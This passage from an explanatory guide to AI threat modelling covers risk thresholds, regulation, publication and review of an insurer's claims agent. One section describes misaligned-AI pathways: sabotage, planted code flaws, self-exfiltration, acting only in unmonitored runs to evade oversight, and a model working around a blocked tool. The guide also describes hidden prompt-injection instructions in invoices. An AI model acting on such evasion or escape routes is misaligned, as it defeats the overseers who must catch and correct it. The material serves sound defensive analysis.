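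The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as models improve. If each developer compared its new model only with its rivals' latest models, every release could add little risk while the total kept growing.

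It's fair to argue, though, that withholding a model may protect nobody if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already public. Google DeepMind lets its staff take this into account when they judge the remaining risk. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the August 2026 report's coverage of both the absolute risk and Anthropic's contribution. Reporting both seems right, because the first shows how dangerous the world is with these models in it and the second shows how much one company could do about that alone.

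### Where thresholds go wrong

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk. A model can therefore pass because nobody thought of the way it could cause catastrophic harm. A fixed list of risks has the same weakness.

Paths can also disappear between versions. METR listed cyber operations among the threat models in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The July 2026 version has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities and publishes results, but a power company couldn't cite its thresholds as evidence that anyone had worked through the blackout example.

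Some thresholds are hard to define. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The company would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible main cause. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. In July it also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A sceptic could say that the company is moving its own limit as its models approach it. The changelog at least lets readers see each change and dispute the reasons for it.

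Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic organises many of its evaluations by threat model, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists trials with people on virology protocols and on a catastrophic biology scenario, along with automated tests for each of the two weapons thresholds. But once a model gets nearly full marks on a test, the next model's score can't show how much more it can do. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", which left the company less confident than in earlier reports.

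In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests and began requiring an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. This approach is more flexible, but it leaves more to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### When the AI system is the threat actor

In the scenarios so far, a person wants to cause harm and the AI system helps. The system may also cause harm by its own actions, without anyone asking it to. For that case, the threat model describes the system's access, goals and opportunities instead of the criminal group's skills and money.

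**Access** covers the system's accounts, tools and data, and the decisions that people base on its work. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting independently and covertly. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. It may later matter in government agencies too.

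**Goals** are harder to write about because nobody can look up what a model wants. The author only needs to record how the system behaves, for example that it looked for a way around a blocked tool in 3 of 1,000 trials because that helped it finish the task. The author can leave open whether the model wants anything. Anthropic's threshold covers sabotage that a system carries out "deliberately or inadvertently".

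**Opportunities** are the times when the system could act before anyone stopped it. Suppose monitoring would catch a harmful action in 90% of runs. If the system acts in three runs chosen at random, the chance that all three actions go unnoticed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if it can tell which runs nobody monitors and acts only in those, monitoring catches nothing. Google DeepMind therefore tracks whether a model can discover details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. Once the company cannot rule out that these abilities would let a model significantly undermine human control, it periodically assesses the risk, including from its own internal use.

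Anthropic has published a series of risk models of this kind. In the pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from models deployed in the summer of 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported heavy internal use for coding and data generation. It did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) explains that Anthropic listed the mitigating factors for each path to harm and estimated how strong each factor was.

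The August 2026 report comes closer to a formula. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including weakening safety research, planting flaws in code for later models to use, escaping with a copy of the model, and influencing decisions in major governments. It divides misalignment into the kind it has already observed, an unknown kind that would appear almost everywhere, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, it considers roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. This is much like the blackout calculation, except that the values can't be multiplied because they are words such as "low" and "somewhat low".

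Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The absence of observed sabotage is reassuring if this claim is true, but if it is false, Anthropic has underestimated both the chance that misalignment exists and the chance that safeguards miss it. A table that changes one input at a time would not show this combined effect, because a single mistake would change several inputs at once. The argument that the eight pathways cover what matters is also fairly weak, because its main support is that Anthropic looked carefully for others.

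Anthropic has since described its alignment risk as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Whether guessed numbers are worth having

An obvious objection is that these numbers are guesses, since there is no long record of AI-assisted blackouts from which to take a rate. A team can also adjust its guesses until the answer falls below the limit, and may not notice it is doing so. Once "$18 million" appears on a slide, people will repeat it without mentioning that the estimates behind it could be off by a factor of ten. The total also omits any path the team didn't think of.

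These are good reasons not to trust the total, but much weaker reasons to avoid the calculation, because the alternative is usually a guess in words. Two reviewers can agree that a risk is "low" when one means a chance of one in a hundred and the other means one in a hundred thousand. If they used numbers, they would discover the disagreement and could trace it to a particular step.

A risk rating expressed in words can also rest on a poor argument. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section of Anthropic's risk report with access to additional non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because of problems with the rigour of the overall argument. Anthropic says that its risk reports "quantify risk", but a reviewer can recalculate little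 from a rating of "very low".

On balance, the numbers are worth writing down, mostly because comparing them helps a developer decide what to investigate next. The blackout table shows that the developer should spend its next month testing safeguards instead of studying how often unaided criminals fail. The table can't establish that the true figure is anywhere near $18 million, so a developer shouldn't release a model merely because the estimate falls just below its limit.

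A few habits make the calculation harder to abuse. The team can write down its inputs and the limit before it works out the result. It can give a low, a middle and a high value for each input and say where each came from. Someone outside the team who doesn't know which answer the team hopes for can supply the most important inputs. If nobody can defend a value even to within a factor of a hundred, it's better to say so and decide on other grounds, such as whether the developer could withdraw the model quickly if the decision turned out to be wrong.

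### When an ordinary deployer needs one

Most deployers don't need a threat model for catastrophic harm. For the claims agent, the exclusions in its risk record are enough. Treating the agent as a threat actor takes a few sentences in the security document about what it can reach, how it behaved in tests when the payment check blocked it, and who reads the log.

A deployer should write a catastrophic threat model if its own product changes one of the steps. This is most likely when:

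- it gives users open-ended access to a very capable model with weaker safeguards than the developer's own product
- it connects the model to specialised equipment, such as an automated biology laboratory
- the system controls something whose failure could kill many people, such as a chemical plant or part of a power grid
- the system works with little supervision inside a government body or an AI company and can reach sensitive systems there

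The deployer's data can matter as much as its tools. Suppose the insurer also covers power stations. Its files would contain engineers' surveys of how each station works and what would damage it, the knowledge the criminal group lacked. If the insurer builds an agent that searches those files and also reads email from strangers, an attacker may be able to extract the surveys. The developer's assessment wouldn't cover this, because the developer has never seen the surveys.

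The insurer could start from the developer's threat model, if the developer will share it, and change the entry for the step where the equipment fails. Or it could store the surveys where the agent can't reach them, which would probably take less time than writing the threat model.

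## Who requires the document and who may read it

So far, only the insurer's own policy has required its threat model. Regulators, standards bodies and large customers ask for similar documents, but most of the binding rules don't mention threat models, and most of the texts that do are advisory.

### Laws, standards and advice

In the US, anyone applying to sell a medical device that can connect to the internet has had to meet Section 524B of the federal food and drug law since 29 March 2023. The section's text in the U.S. Code, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires applicants to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities after launch and a list of the device's software components, and to maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. It does not mention threat models. The Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) says applicants "should"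 submit one, and explains that "should" means recommended, not required.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard specifically for AI. In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Principle 3, on threats, contains both. ETSI calls deployers "System Operators".

| Who | What ETSI's wording asks |
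|---|---|
| Developers and deployers | They "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems" |
| Developers and deployers | Threat modelling "should include regular reviews and updates" and address attacks specific to AI |
| Developers and deployers | The process "shall be conducted" to address the risks of any new or updated setting |
| Deployers | They "shall apply controls to risks", considering cost and the company's risk tolerance |
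| Developers | Threats they cannot resolve "shall be communicated" to deployers |
| Deployers | They "shall communicate this information to End-users" |
| Deployers | They "should attain assurance" that outside parties can address the risks they are responsible for |

A company could conform to Principle 3 without considering data poisoning, because ETSI only recommends covering it. The duty to pass on unresolved threats is stricter and probably more useful to the insurer. If David C is right that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, the model's developer has to tell the insurer about it, and the insurer has to tell its end-users. These certainly include the claims clerks and may also include policyholders, since ETSI counts consumers who use an AI system for any purpose as end-users. Read literally, the standard might oblige the insurer to warn every claimant, including dishonest ones,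 that text in an invoice can mislead its agent.

Principle 3 does not name a document or anyone who must approve it. Elsewhere in the standard, developers and deployers "shall" document an AI system's purpose, its security risks and their mitigation strategies when deciding whether to create it. Developers "shall" also keep an audit trail of the design, but they only "should" make it available to deployers, so a developer could refuse the insurer's request for it and still conform. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but adoption alone doesn't bind a company. That usually takes a law, a contract or the company's own claim of conformity.

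The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding. As Kohnfelder and Shostack explain, from late 2027 Article 13 will require manufacturers of many digital products to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation. They reasonably argue that a threat model is an essential part of such an assessment, but they go too far in calling the rule "tantamount" to requiring manufacturers to publish one. Under EU product law, manufacturers normally keep technical documentation on file for the authorities. The information that accompanies the product can be much shorter. It has to cover, for example, known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, and a manufacturer could probably do that in a few paragraphs. The insurer isn't selling its claims agent, so the Act would affect it mainly through the products it buys.

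Government agencies also publish voluntary guidance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart, CISA, jointly issued *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in 2023, which advise organisations to model threats to an AI system while designing it. ETSI lists these guidelines among the references for Principle 3. The US standards institute, NIST, covers AI models in SP 800-218A, a supplement to its general framework for secure software development. The general framework includes threat modeling as one of several ways to assess a design's risks.

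Buyers can demand more than either agency. Kohnfelder and Shostack report that Australian guidance on buying operational technology (computers that control physical equipment) calls for a "full and detailed threat model" as a procurement requirement. This is the most direct request, and a buyer can enforce it by choosing another supplier.

| Text | What the organisation writes | When | Who reads it | Is it binding? | If it is missing |
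|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (U.S. Code) | Vulnerability plan, list of software components, evidence of security | With the application to sell a device | FDA reviewers | Yes | The applicant has not met the law |
| FDA guidance | Threat model, diagrams, linked tests | With the same application | FDA reviewers | No, other approaches are possible | Questions, and rejection if the other evidence is inadequate |
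| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security risks and mitigation strategies | When deciding to build | No named reader, but users learn of unresolved threats | Only through a law, contract or claim of conformity | The organisation cannot claim to conform |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Cybersecurity risk assessment | Before sale, from late 2027 | Authorities | Yes, for manufacturers of covered products | Authorities can act against the manufacturer |
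| NCSC and CISA guidelines, NIST SP 800-218A | An analysis of threats or risks | During design and development | The organisation itself | No | Nothing directly |
| Australian procurement guidance | A "full and detailed threat model" | Before purchase | The buyer | Only if the buyer insists | The buyer can go elsewhere |

### What the FDA asks to see

The FDA is the best of these to study in detail because its reviewers work outside the company and can keep a product off the market. Its security objectives also apply to devices that contain AI.

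Before Section 524B existed, the FDA had already rejected applications "based on cybersecurity concerns alone", according to Fu (2021), then the agency's acting director of medical device cybersecurity. A manufacturer may leave out the threat model, but it must then convince reviewers in some other way, and most would probably find writing one easier. The February 2026 guidance replaced a version from June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA issued the new version under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications, so a team that followed the earlier one should not have to start again.

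The FDA recommends that a threat model identify risks and mitigations across the whole system, including the hospital network and the servers that send updates. It should state its assumptions and cover risks from suppliers, manufacturing, maintenance and disposal. Manufacturers can choose their own method but should explain the choice.

The FDA gives the example of assuming that hospital networks are hostile, so an attacker can alter, drop and replay any message. Most of the assumptions that Van Landuyt and Joosen collected did the opposite and ruled threats out. Like the FDA, the insurer could assume that an attacker controls every word of every attachment. If this is false, the team has at worst built some protection it didn't need.

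Manufacturers should also submit at least four kinds of "view", each consisting of diagrams and an explanation. The last column lists possible equivalents for the claims agent.

| View | What it shows | At the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Global system | The device and all its connections, including cloud services and patients' home networks | The data flow diagram, with the developer's model and the bank |
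| Multi-patient harm | How the system prevents or responds to an attack that could harm many patients | One hidden instruction or bad update that affects thousands of claims |
| Updateability and patchability | The whole path of an update, including equipment the manufacturer doesn't control | How new model versions, instructions and libraries reach the live agent |
| Security use cases | Each function that an attacker could make unsafe, in states such as starting up, standby and delivering therapy | Paying a claim, sending a letter, restarting after a failure |

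The insurer's team is most likely to lack the multi-patient view. The FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart at once, leaving too few staff to watch every patient. This is dangerous even if no single monitor is badly broken. If the claims team drew the equivalent view, it would notice that the agent's payments have a daily limit but its letters don't. A single fault could send thousands of customers a wrong decision overnight, even if every letter went to the correct address.

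The FDA expects more detail for riskier devices. A device with only a USB port may need one diagram for each of the first three views, while a device with wireless and cloud connections may need several. A manufacturer can leave out a view that doesn't apply if it explains why, and it doesn't have to repeat material from another view. The FDA asks for less before a clinical trial, but it recommends that the consent form tell patients about the cybersecurity risks. The insurer might consider something similar if it runs a pilot on real claims.

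### Following a threat to its test

The FDA wants reviewers to be able to follow each risk from the threat model, through the risk assessment and the list of software components, to the tests. Suppose a manufacturer makes software that sounds alarms at a central nursing station. The chain for one threat might be:

1. A security use case view shows an alarm travelling from a bedside monitor to the nursing station.
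2. The threat model records that someone on the hospital network could change or block the alarm.
3. The risk assessment rates how easily someone could do this and how badly it could hurt a patient.
4. The design encrypts each message, checks who sent it and warns staff if messages stop arriving.
5. A tester tries to forge, alter and block alarms, and the report gives the results.
6. The manufacturer explains what risk remains.

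In the third step, the FDA recommends judging how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, because it considers the likelihood of an attack impossible to calculate from historical data. If a hired tester exploited a flaw, the manufacturer should expect attackers to exploit it more easily over the device's life. The insurer ranked attacks by reach because it lacked the same data.

The FDA also asks for any outside tester's original report, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's summary. A penetration test report should include the testers' expertise and independence, the scope, duration and methods of the test, and the findings. If the manufacturer postpones a fix, it should submit a plan that covers when the fix is expected, whether devices sold in the meantime will get it, and how long it will take to reach them.

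The fourth row of the insurer's threat table would fail this last test because it gives no date for moving the payment check to its own server. Without a deadline, the temporary safeguard, in which a clerk confirms every payment, could easily last for years.

A team with an AI agent shouldn't copy one part of the guidance. The FDA lists a change to an algorithm, with no change to the software's structure or connections, among the changes unlikely to affect a device's cybersecurity. That is reasonable for a formula that calculates a dose, but a new version of a language model can fit the same diagram and be much more likely to follow hidden instructions.

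### What reviewers send back

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the agency puts an electronic 510(k) application on hold if its cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments. An application can therefore stall before anyone judges the analysis. In a 510(k) application, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

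After that, reviewers assess the substance and send the applicant a list of deficiencies. In the guidance, the FDA gives the example of nursing station software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently identified threat. The reviewer may ask for more performance data. If the data is inadequate, the FDA would probably find that the device is not substantially equivalent, because nurses depend on accurate alarms.

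The FDA does not appear to publish a count of cybersecurity deficiencies, so outsiders can't tell which are most common. The nearest official figure comes from minutes of its fee negotiations with industry, where the FDA reported that 90% of all deficiencies it cites in marketing applications, not just cybersecurity ones, now include a statement of their basis. Stating the basis is a good practice for the insurer's reviewer to copy, since a team can respond to "the diagram omits the link to the bank, so we can't tell who can send payment orders" much more easily than to "diagram incomplete".

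Eric Henry of the law firm King & Spalding warned that reviewers who cannot clearly see all four views will send a deficiency, according to RAPS (2025), a society for people who work in regulatory affairs. Another practitioner in the same article advised helping reviewers find what they need as they work through their template. This advice would probably help get an application through, but it is based on the experience of people who sell or prepare applications. The FDA cautions that its table of documents is not meant to be merely a checklist, and a manufacturer could label four diagrams correctly and still miss the most important threat.

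### The case for publishing

The FDA's reviewers see the threat model, while users get labelling that covers details such as the device's network connections, software components and end-of-support date. Manufacturers can put some of the labelling behind a login. If a manufacturer leaves a risk for users to manage, the FDA recommends testing whether users can do so.

Kohnfelder and Shostack want manufacturers to publish their threat models. Their main argument is that the people who connect a product to other systems need the analysis and can't easily reproduce it. A hospital choosing an infusion pump might learn from a published diagram that one pump sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud, while another can store them on site. An engineer could see whether a component checks its own inputs or leaves that to the surrounding system. Sharing the document under a confidentiality agreement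 provides some of these benefits, but usually too late to help a hospital decide which pumps to consider.

Supporters of publication also argue that it helps the company. Buyers now send suppliers long security questionnaires, and a published threat model could replace some of the answers. Outsiders may also point out errors in it. And a company that has done good work can show it to customers, which gives it an advantage over competitors that offer no evidence of theirs.

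Kohnfelder and Shostack list more than ten precedents. Shostack helped write one of the earliest, a 2001 paper on the security of a privacy product from Zero-Knowledge Systems. Others cover SecureDrop (a system for sending documents to journalists), the Kubernetes and cURL software projects, and Meta's private processing of WhatsApp messages for AI features. Apple and Google published the risks and mitigations of their system for warning people about exposure to COVID-19. Kohnfelder and Shostack think this improved a bitter public argument, because many objections had been to designs that critics had only imagined.

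These cases show that publishing is possible, even for systems that attackers care about. They are weaker evidence that publishing is usually wise. Kohnfelder and Shostack did not do a formal survey, and organisations with strong designs are probably the most willing to publish. Nobody in these examples measured whether attacks became more or less frequent afterwards.

### Whether publication guides attackers

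Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the objection that a published threat model helps attackers, because it describes how a company has secured its product, not how to break it. If publishing an entry would be dangerous, they argue, the entry has probably exposed a real vulnerability, which the company should fix instead of hiding. They rely on the old principle of open design, under which a system's security should never depend on keeping the design secret. In their experience, the only real difficulty arises with products already on sale, when a company leaves a weakness in place to stay compatible with older versions, and they think customers should know even then.

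They also mention Natanz, the Iranian nuclear facility that the Stuxnet malware reached despite what was presumably great secrecy. This example shows only that secrecy can fail against a very determined attacker. Secrecy may still help against people who might defraud an insurer, most of whom have much less patience than whoever built Stuxnet.

The reply is convincing for designs. A fraudster gains little from learning that ordinary software checks each of the claims agent's payments, and an outsider who reads about the check might notice something it misses. The reply is less convincing for settings. The insurer's document gives the exact limits on automatic payments, so a policyholder who reads it knows how large a false claim can be and still fall within them. The insurer can't fix this, because any limit that allows automatic payments lets some false claims through.

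Open design doesn't require the insurer to publish these numbers. The principle has always allowed secret keys and passwords, which are easy to change if they leak, and a payment limit is similar. Kohnfelder and Shostack accept something close to this for banknotes. Everyone knows that the printers include secret marks for detecting forgeries, but only a few people know what the marks are.

### Preparing a version for outsiders

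Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest roughly these steps for turning an internal threat model into a public one:

1. Collect the threat model and the documents it depends on.
2. Adjust the level of detail for outside readers.
3. Remove unrelated internal material, such as employees' names and links to bug reports.
4. Redact trade secrets and confidential information.
5. Add back any context that readers now need.
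6. Reread the result as an attacker would.
7. Consider a standard format, then edit the text and get the final approvals.

They advise against deleting a threat just because the company has dealt with it, unless the threat no longer exists, for instance because the company removed the network connection it depended on. They also want the document to keep the mitigations, at least in outline, because readers otherwise can't judge whether they are adequate.

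Suppose an employer that buys health cover for its staff asks the insurer how the claims agent works. The insurer might adapt three of its entries like this:

| Internal entry | Version for the employer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After two automatic payments on a policy in 90 days, a clerk decides. | We limit automatic payments on each policy, and a person reviews claims beyond the limit. | The exact limit would help a dishonest policyholder. |
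| The model obeyed 4 of 300 invoices with hidden instructions, and the payment check refused all 4. | The same sentence, without the wording of the four invoices. | The result supports the claim, but the wording could be reused. |
| The payment check will move to its own server. | None yet. The insurer finishes the move first. | Describing the gap would help an attacker, and leaving it out would mislead the employer. |

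The third entry is the hardest. Kohnfelder and Shostack warn that a published threat model that omits a real threat can give attackers a hint. Waiting until the move is complete avoids both problems and may give the insurer a reason to set a date.

The insurer will probably read more threat models than it publishes, because it depends on the model's developer, the supplier of the wrapper and perhaps a dozen software libraries. Before signing a contract, it could ask each major supplier for a threat model, or at least for the list of unresolved threats that ETSI requires developers to pass on. A supplier may have good reasons to refuse, but the insurer would then have to assume the worst about the parts it can't see.

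### When the path itself is dangerous

Kohnfelder and Shostack mention nuclear weapons and banknotes as designs that people believe would stay secure even if the details became public. That argument is about protecting an object from attackers. It mostly fails for a threat model of catastrophic misuse, which describes how someone could use the product to harm other people.

The reply holds only if the publisher can fix whatever the document exposes. The insurer can repair a faulty payment check, but the developer in the blackout example can't replace a power company's old equipment, and no AI company can remove people's vulnerability to a pathogen. The company can only improve its own safeguards, and anyone who finds help elsewhere can still follow the same path.

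The document would also help an attacker plan by setting out the steps and identifying the hardest one. The blackout example is vague enough to be harmless, but a version detailed enough for an engineer to check properly would have to discuss which equipment matters and what knowledge attackers usually lack.

The blackout calculation, which uses invented numbers, gives a rough idea of the cost of publishing the threat model. If publication prompted another ten attempts a year, the added harm would rise from $18 million to $28 million. Publication could still be worthwhile if outsiders' criticism led to better safeguards, but those safeguards would have to reduce the share of attackers who get past them from 10% to about 6.4% just to offset the extra attempts. These figures leave out any increase in the attackers' skill.

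Complete secrecy is a poor alternative, because a developer could then announce that the risk is low and nobody could check. METR was able to challenge one of Anthropic's conclusions partly because Anthropic showed it material that wasn't public. Power companies would also benefit from knowing which step they could make harder. The developer can get much of the value of publication by giving each group what it needs:

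- The public gets the kinds of harm, the thresholds, the general safeguards and the conclusion, with the developer's confidence in it.
- Vetted outside reviewers get the steps, the estimates and the test results, and publish their own judgement of whether the conclusion follows.
- Defenders such as power companies get the details of the step they can block.
- A few people inside the developer keep anything that works as an instruction, such as a jailbreak that succeeded.

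The public version should state that material has been withheld and why, as California's SB 53 generally requires when large developers redact the safety frameworks they have to publish. Otherwise a developer could claim that an analysis is too dangerous to share when it never did one. The outside reviewers can confirm that the withheld material exists and covers the subject the developer says it does.

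Under this arrangement, the developer often chooses the reviewers, and a small group will miss things that a thousand readers would notice. But when nobody can close an attack path, I think these weaknesses are preferable to publishing a detailed plan for exploiting it.

When the threat actor is the AI system itself, its developer also has to consider whether the system will read the document. If the developer publishes which runs nobody monitors, that information could end up in the training data of later models. The insurer has a smaller version of this problem. If it lets the claims agent search the company's files, a fraudster could email the agent and ask for the payment limits. The team should therefore store the threat model where the agent can't reach it.

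## Checking the document at the review gate

A reviewer usually has a few days to judge a document that took a team weeks to write. It makes sense to start with the checks that take minutes, because a failure there can save days of work on the wrong system. Roughly in order of cost, the reviewer checks that:

1. the document exists and describes the version that will go live
2. it has every required part
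3. it covers the system's real data flows and permissions
4. each threat leads to a mitigation, a test and a result
5. the mitigations work
6. someone entitled to accept the residual risk has accepted it

### What each check can show

To check the version, the reviewer compares the model version, instructions and wrapper release in the document with those in the live settings, which a script can do in seconds. If the model name always points to the developer's newest version, a document that matches today could be wrong next week. A match shows that the document is about the right system, but not whether the analysis is good.

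A reviewer can check for missing parts in perhaps half an hour. The claims agent's document needs a scope, a diagram, assets, actors, permissions, threats with their mitigations and tests, assumptions, residual risk, and a record of the risks the team excluded. A complete set of headings proves little because a team can fill them all with vague text. A missing part is more informative. If the document lists no assumptions, for example, the team has almost certainly made some without noticing.

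To check the data flows and permissions, the reviewer needs information that the team didn't write for the review. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006), in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security*, pointed out that experts reviewed these diagrams by hand and that a diagram might not include every way into the finished software. They compared the diagram as designed with one of the system as built. An insurer's reviewer can do a rough version of this comparison in a few hours by exporting the list of tools from the live wrapper, the permissions from each account and the outside addresses in a week of logs. Anything in these exports that is missing from the document is a gap. The logs only contain what somebody used that week, so a dormant permission will appear only in the account settings, if anywhere. Even a perfect diagram doesn't show that the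 team thought of every threat to the flows on it.

Tracing is slower because the reviewer should do it for every threat. The reviewer opens the test report behind each entry and checks that it covers the right mitigation and version. This shows that somebody ran a test, but the test may have been too easy. For example, a team could truthfully report that the agent ignored 300 hidden instructions even if all 300 used the same sentence.

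Finding out whether the mitigations work means running tests again, ideally with attacks the team hasn't seen. This check takes the most work, and a mitigation that passes may still fail against attacks nobody tried.

The hardest question is whether the residual risk is acceptable. Part of it is easy to check, since anyone can look up whether the person who signed had the authority to do so. But no test can determine how much fraud an insurer should tolerate. The reviewer can ask the head of claims to explain in a sentence or two what could go wrong and what it would cost. If the head of claims answers that "security said it was fine", they signed without accepting the risk.

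If the version is wrong, the reviewer should stop there. If a later check fails, it's usually better to finish the remaining checks and report all the problems together, since each return can delay the team by several days.

### What HITRUST's assessors look for

The certification body HITRUST instructs its assessors on two requirements, one on the threat register mentioned earlier and one on threat modeling. It breaks the requirements into "evaluative elements", which an assessor considers separately.

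| | Threat register (5 elements) | Threat modeling (7 elements) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A description of each threat; the parts of the AI system it concerns | Exposure to the identified threats; countermeasures in place; further countermeasures needed, given the organisation's risk tolerance and the system's risk category |
| Timing | Before deploying new models; at least every six months; when a related security incident occurs | The same three occasions, and whenever the organisation identifies a new threat |
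| Sample test | Pick entries from the register and confirm that each has the required content | Pick recent threats and incidents and look for evidence that threat modeling followed |
| Possible measure | Share of threats that the organisation documented correctly | Share of threats and incidents for which it did no threat modeling |

For each requirement, the assessor checks whether the organisation has a policy, has procedures, has carried them out, measures the results, and deals with the problems it finds. The policy may be "written or undocumented", so an unwritten policy is acceptable even though the requirement is about documentation.

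Seven of the twelve elements concern timing. An assessor can easily verify these from dates, and they catch threat models that a team wrote once and never opened again. The two requirements are weaker on substance. An assessor could confirm that an entry describes prompt injection and names the model without learning whether the payment check stops it. Neither requirement covers who accepted the remaining risk. HITRUST has a third requirement in the same group, on security evaluations such as red teaming, with the heading "Are the countermeasures working?" An organisation that borrows the first two for its own gate should also borrow the third, and add a rule about who signs to accept the remaining risk.

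The insurer could seek the certificate because it has built a model into its own system. It could not do so if its staff only pasted claims into another company's chatbot. For a system that uses generative AI, HITRUST adds between 41 and 44 AI requirements to a general security assessment, which has 44 requirements in its smallest version and 182 in the next. The claims agent would probably have to meet all 44 AI requirements, since its wrapper puts confidential policy details into the model's input. The insurer can reuse some of its AI supplier's results, but each company has to identify threats for itself.

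HITRUST certifies companies despite some deficiencies, so a customer can't assume that a certified company's threat modeling was adequate. The certificate covers security but not what HITRUST calls AI safety, so it is no evidence about a threat model for catastrophic harm. HITRUST advertises that 99.62% of its certified environments had no breach, but that figure isn't specific to AI, and companies that volunteer for certification may have been safer to begin with.

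HITRUST introduced the AI requirements with version 11.4.0 of its framework, although its online specification still calls them "draft". The latest version appears to be 11.8.0, which HITRUST (2026) released on 8 May. HITRUST announced no change to either requirement, but it continued to merge overlapping requirements, so an organisation should copy the wording and reference numbers from the version it will use. Version 11.8.0 also added a mapping to OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications.

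### How many mitigations to test

HITRUST tells assessors to take samples where possible, but neither requirement gives a sample size. Suppose the claims agent's full document claims 40 mitigations and four of these claims are false. Perhaps the team never switched on one safeguard, and a later update broke another. If the reviewer tests mitigations at random, the chance that the first one is sound is 36/40. The chance that the second is sound too is 35/39, and so on. For ten tests, the chance of finding nothing wrong is

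36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31 ≈ 0.30

so the reviewer has about a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. Testing 20 raises this to about 95%.

| False claims among 40 | Test 5 | Test 10 | Test 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 96% | over 99% |

Sampling works well for catching a careless team but can easily miss a single bad mitigation. If one mitigation's failure could cost the insurer far more than the others, the reviewer should test it at every review and sample randomly from the rest. For the claims agent, the payment check's main rules should be tested every time.

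The calculation assumes that the reviewer picks the sample and the team doesn't know which mitigations will be in it. If the team chooses, it will offer the ones it trusts most. The calculation also assumes that testing a false mitigation always exposes it. If a test does so only half the time, which is quite possible when the mitigation depends on a model's behaviour, ten tests have about a 42% chance of finding a problem instead of 70%.

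One false claim in a sample of ten suggests that about four of the document's 40 claims are false. If the team fixes only that one before the reviewer approves the launch, about three false claims will probably remain. The reasonable response is to test the other 30 claims, or to have the team test them and then take a new sample.

### What helps a reviewer judge a threat

Before testing a mitigation, the reviewer has to decide whether the threat is real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* notes that threat analysis has no agreed definition of when it is done, so somebody has to validate the threats, which slows the work. It would help to know which material makes that person more accurate.

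In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed actual threats with fabricated ones. The students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, and some also had a data flow diagram. Those students considered the data flow diagram useful, but it did not significantly affect how well they validated the threats.

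In *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Mbaka (2025) reported similar results from a follow-up with four groups, which tested data flow diagrams and advice from a language model. Having some of this material was no better than having none, and having more of it did not help further. The study found the diagrams and the model's advice equivalent. Participants considered some of the text more useful, such as the description of the threat itself. That fits the earlier finding that vague entries are hard to judge, though the students' opinion of the diagrams is a reason to give little weight to what people say helped them.

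These experiments are not a good reason to drop the diagram. The participants judged threats already on a list, but a reviewer also has to notice what is missing, and an undeclared connection is much easier to spot on a diagram. Most of Mbaka's participants were students, and Mbaka lists bias in how the researchers created the material as a limitation. The model's advice also dates from mid-2025 at the latest, and current models may give better advice. The results do suggest that attaching more material to each entry won't make the reviewer more accurate, so a team's time is probably better spent explaining clearly how the attack would happen.

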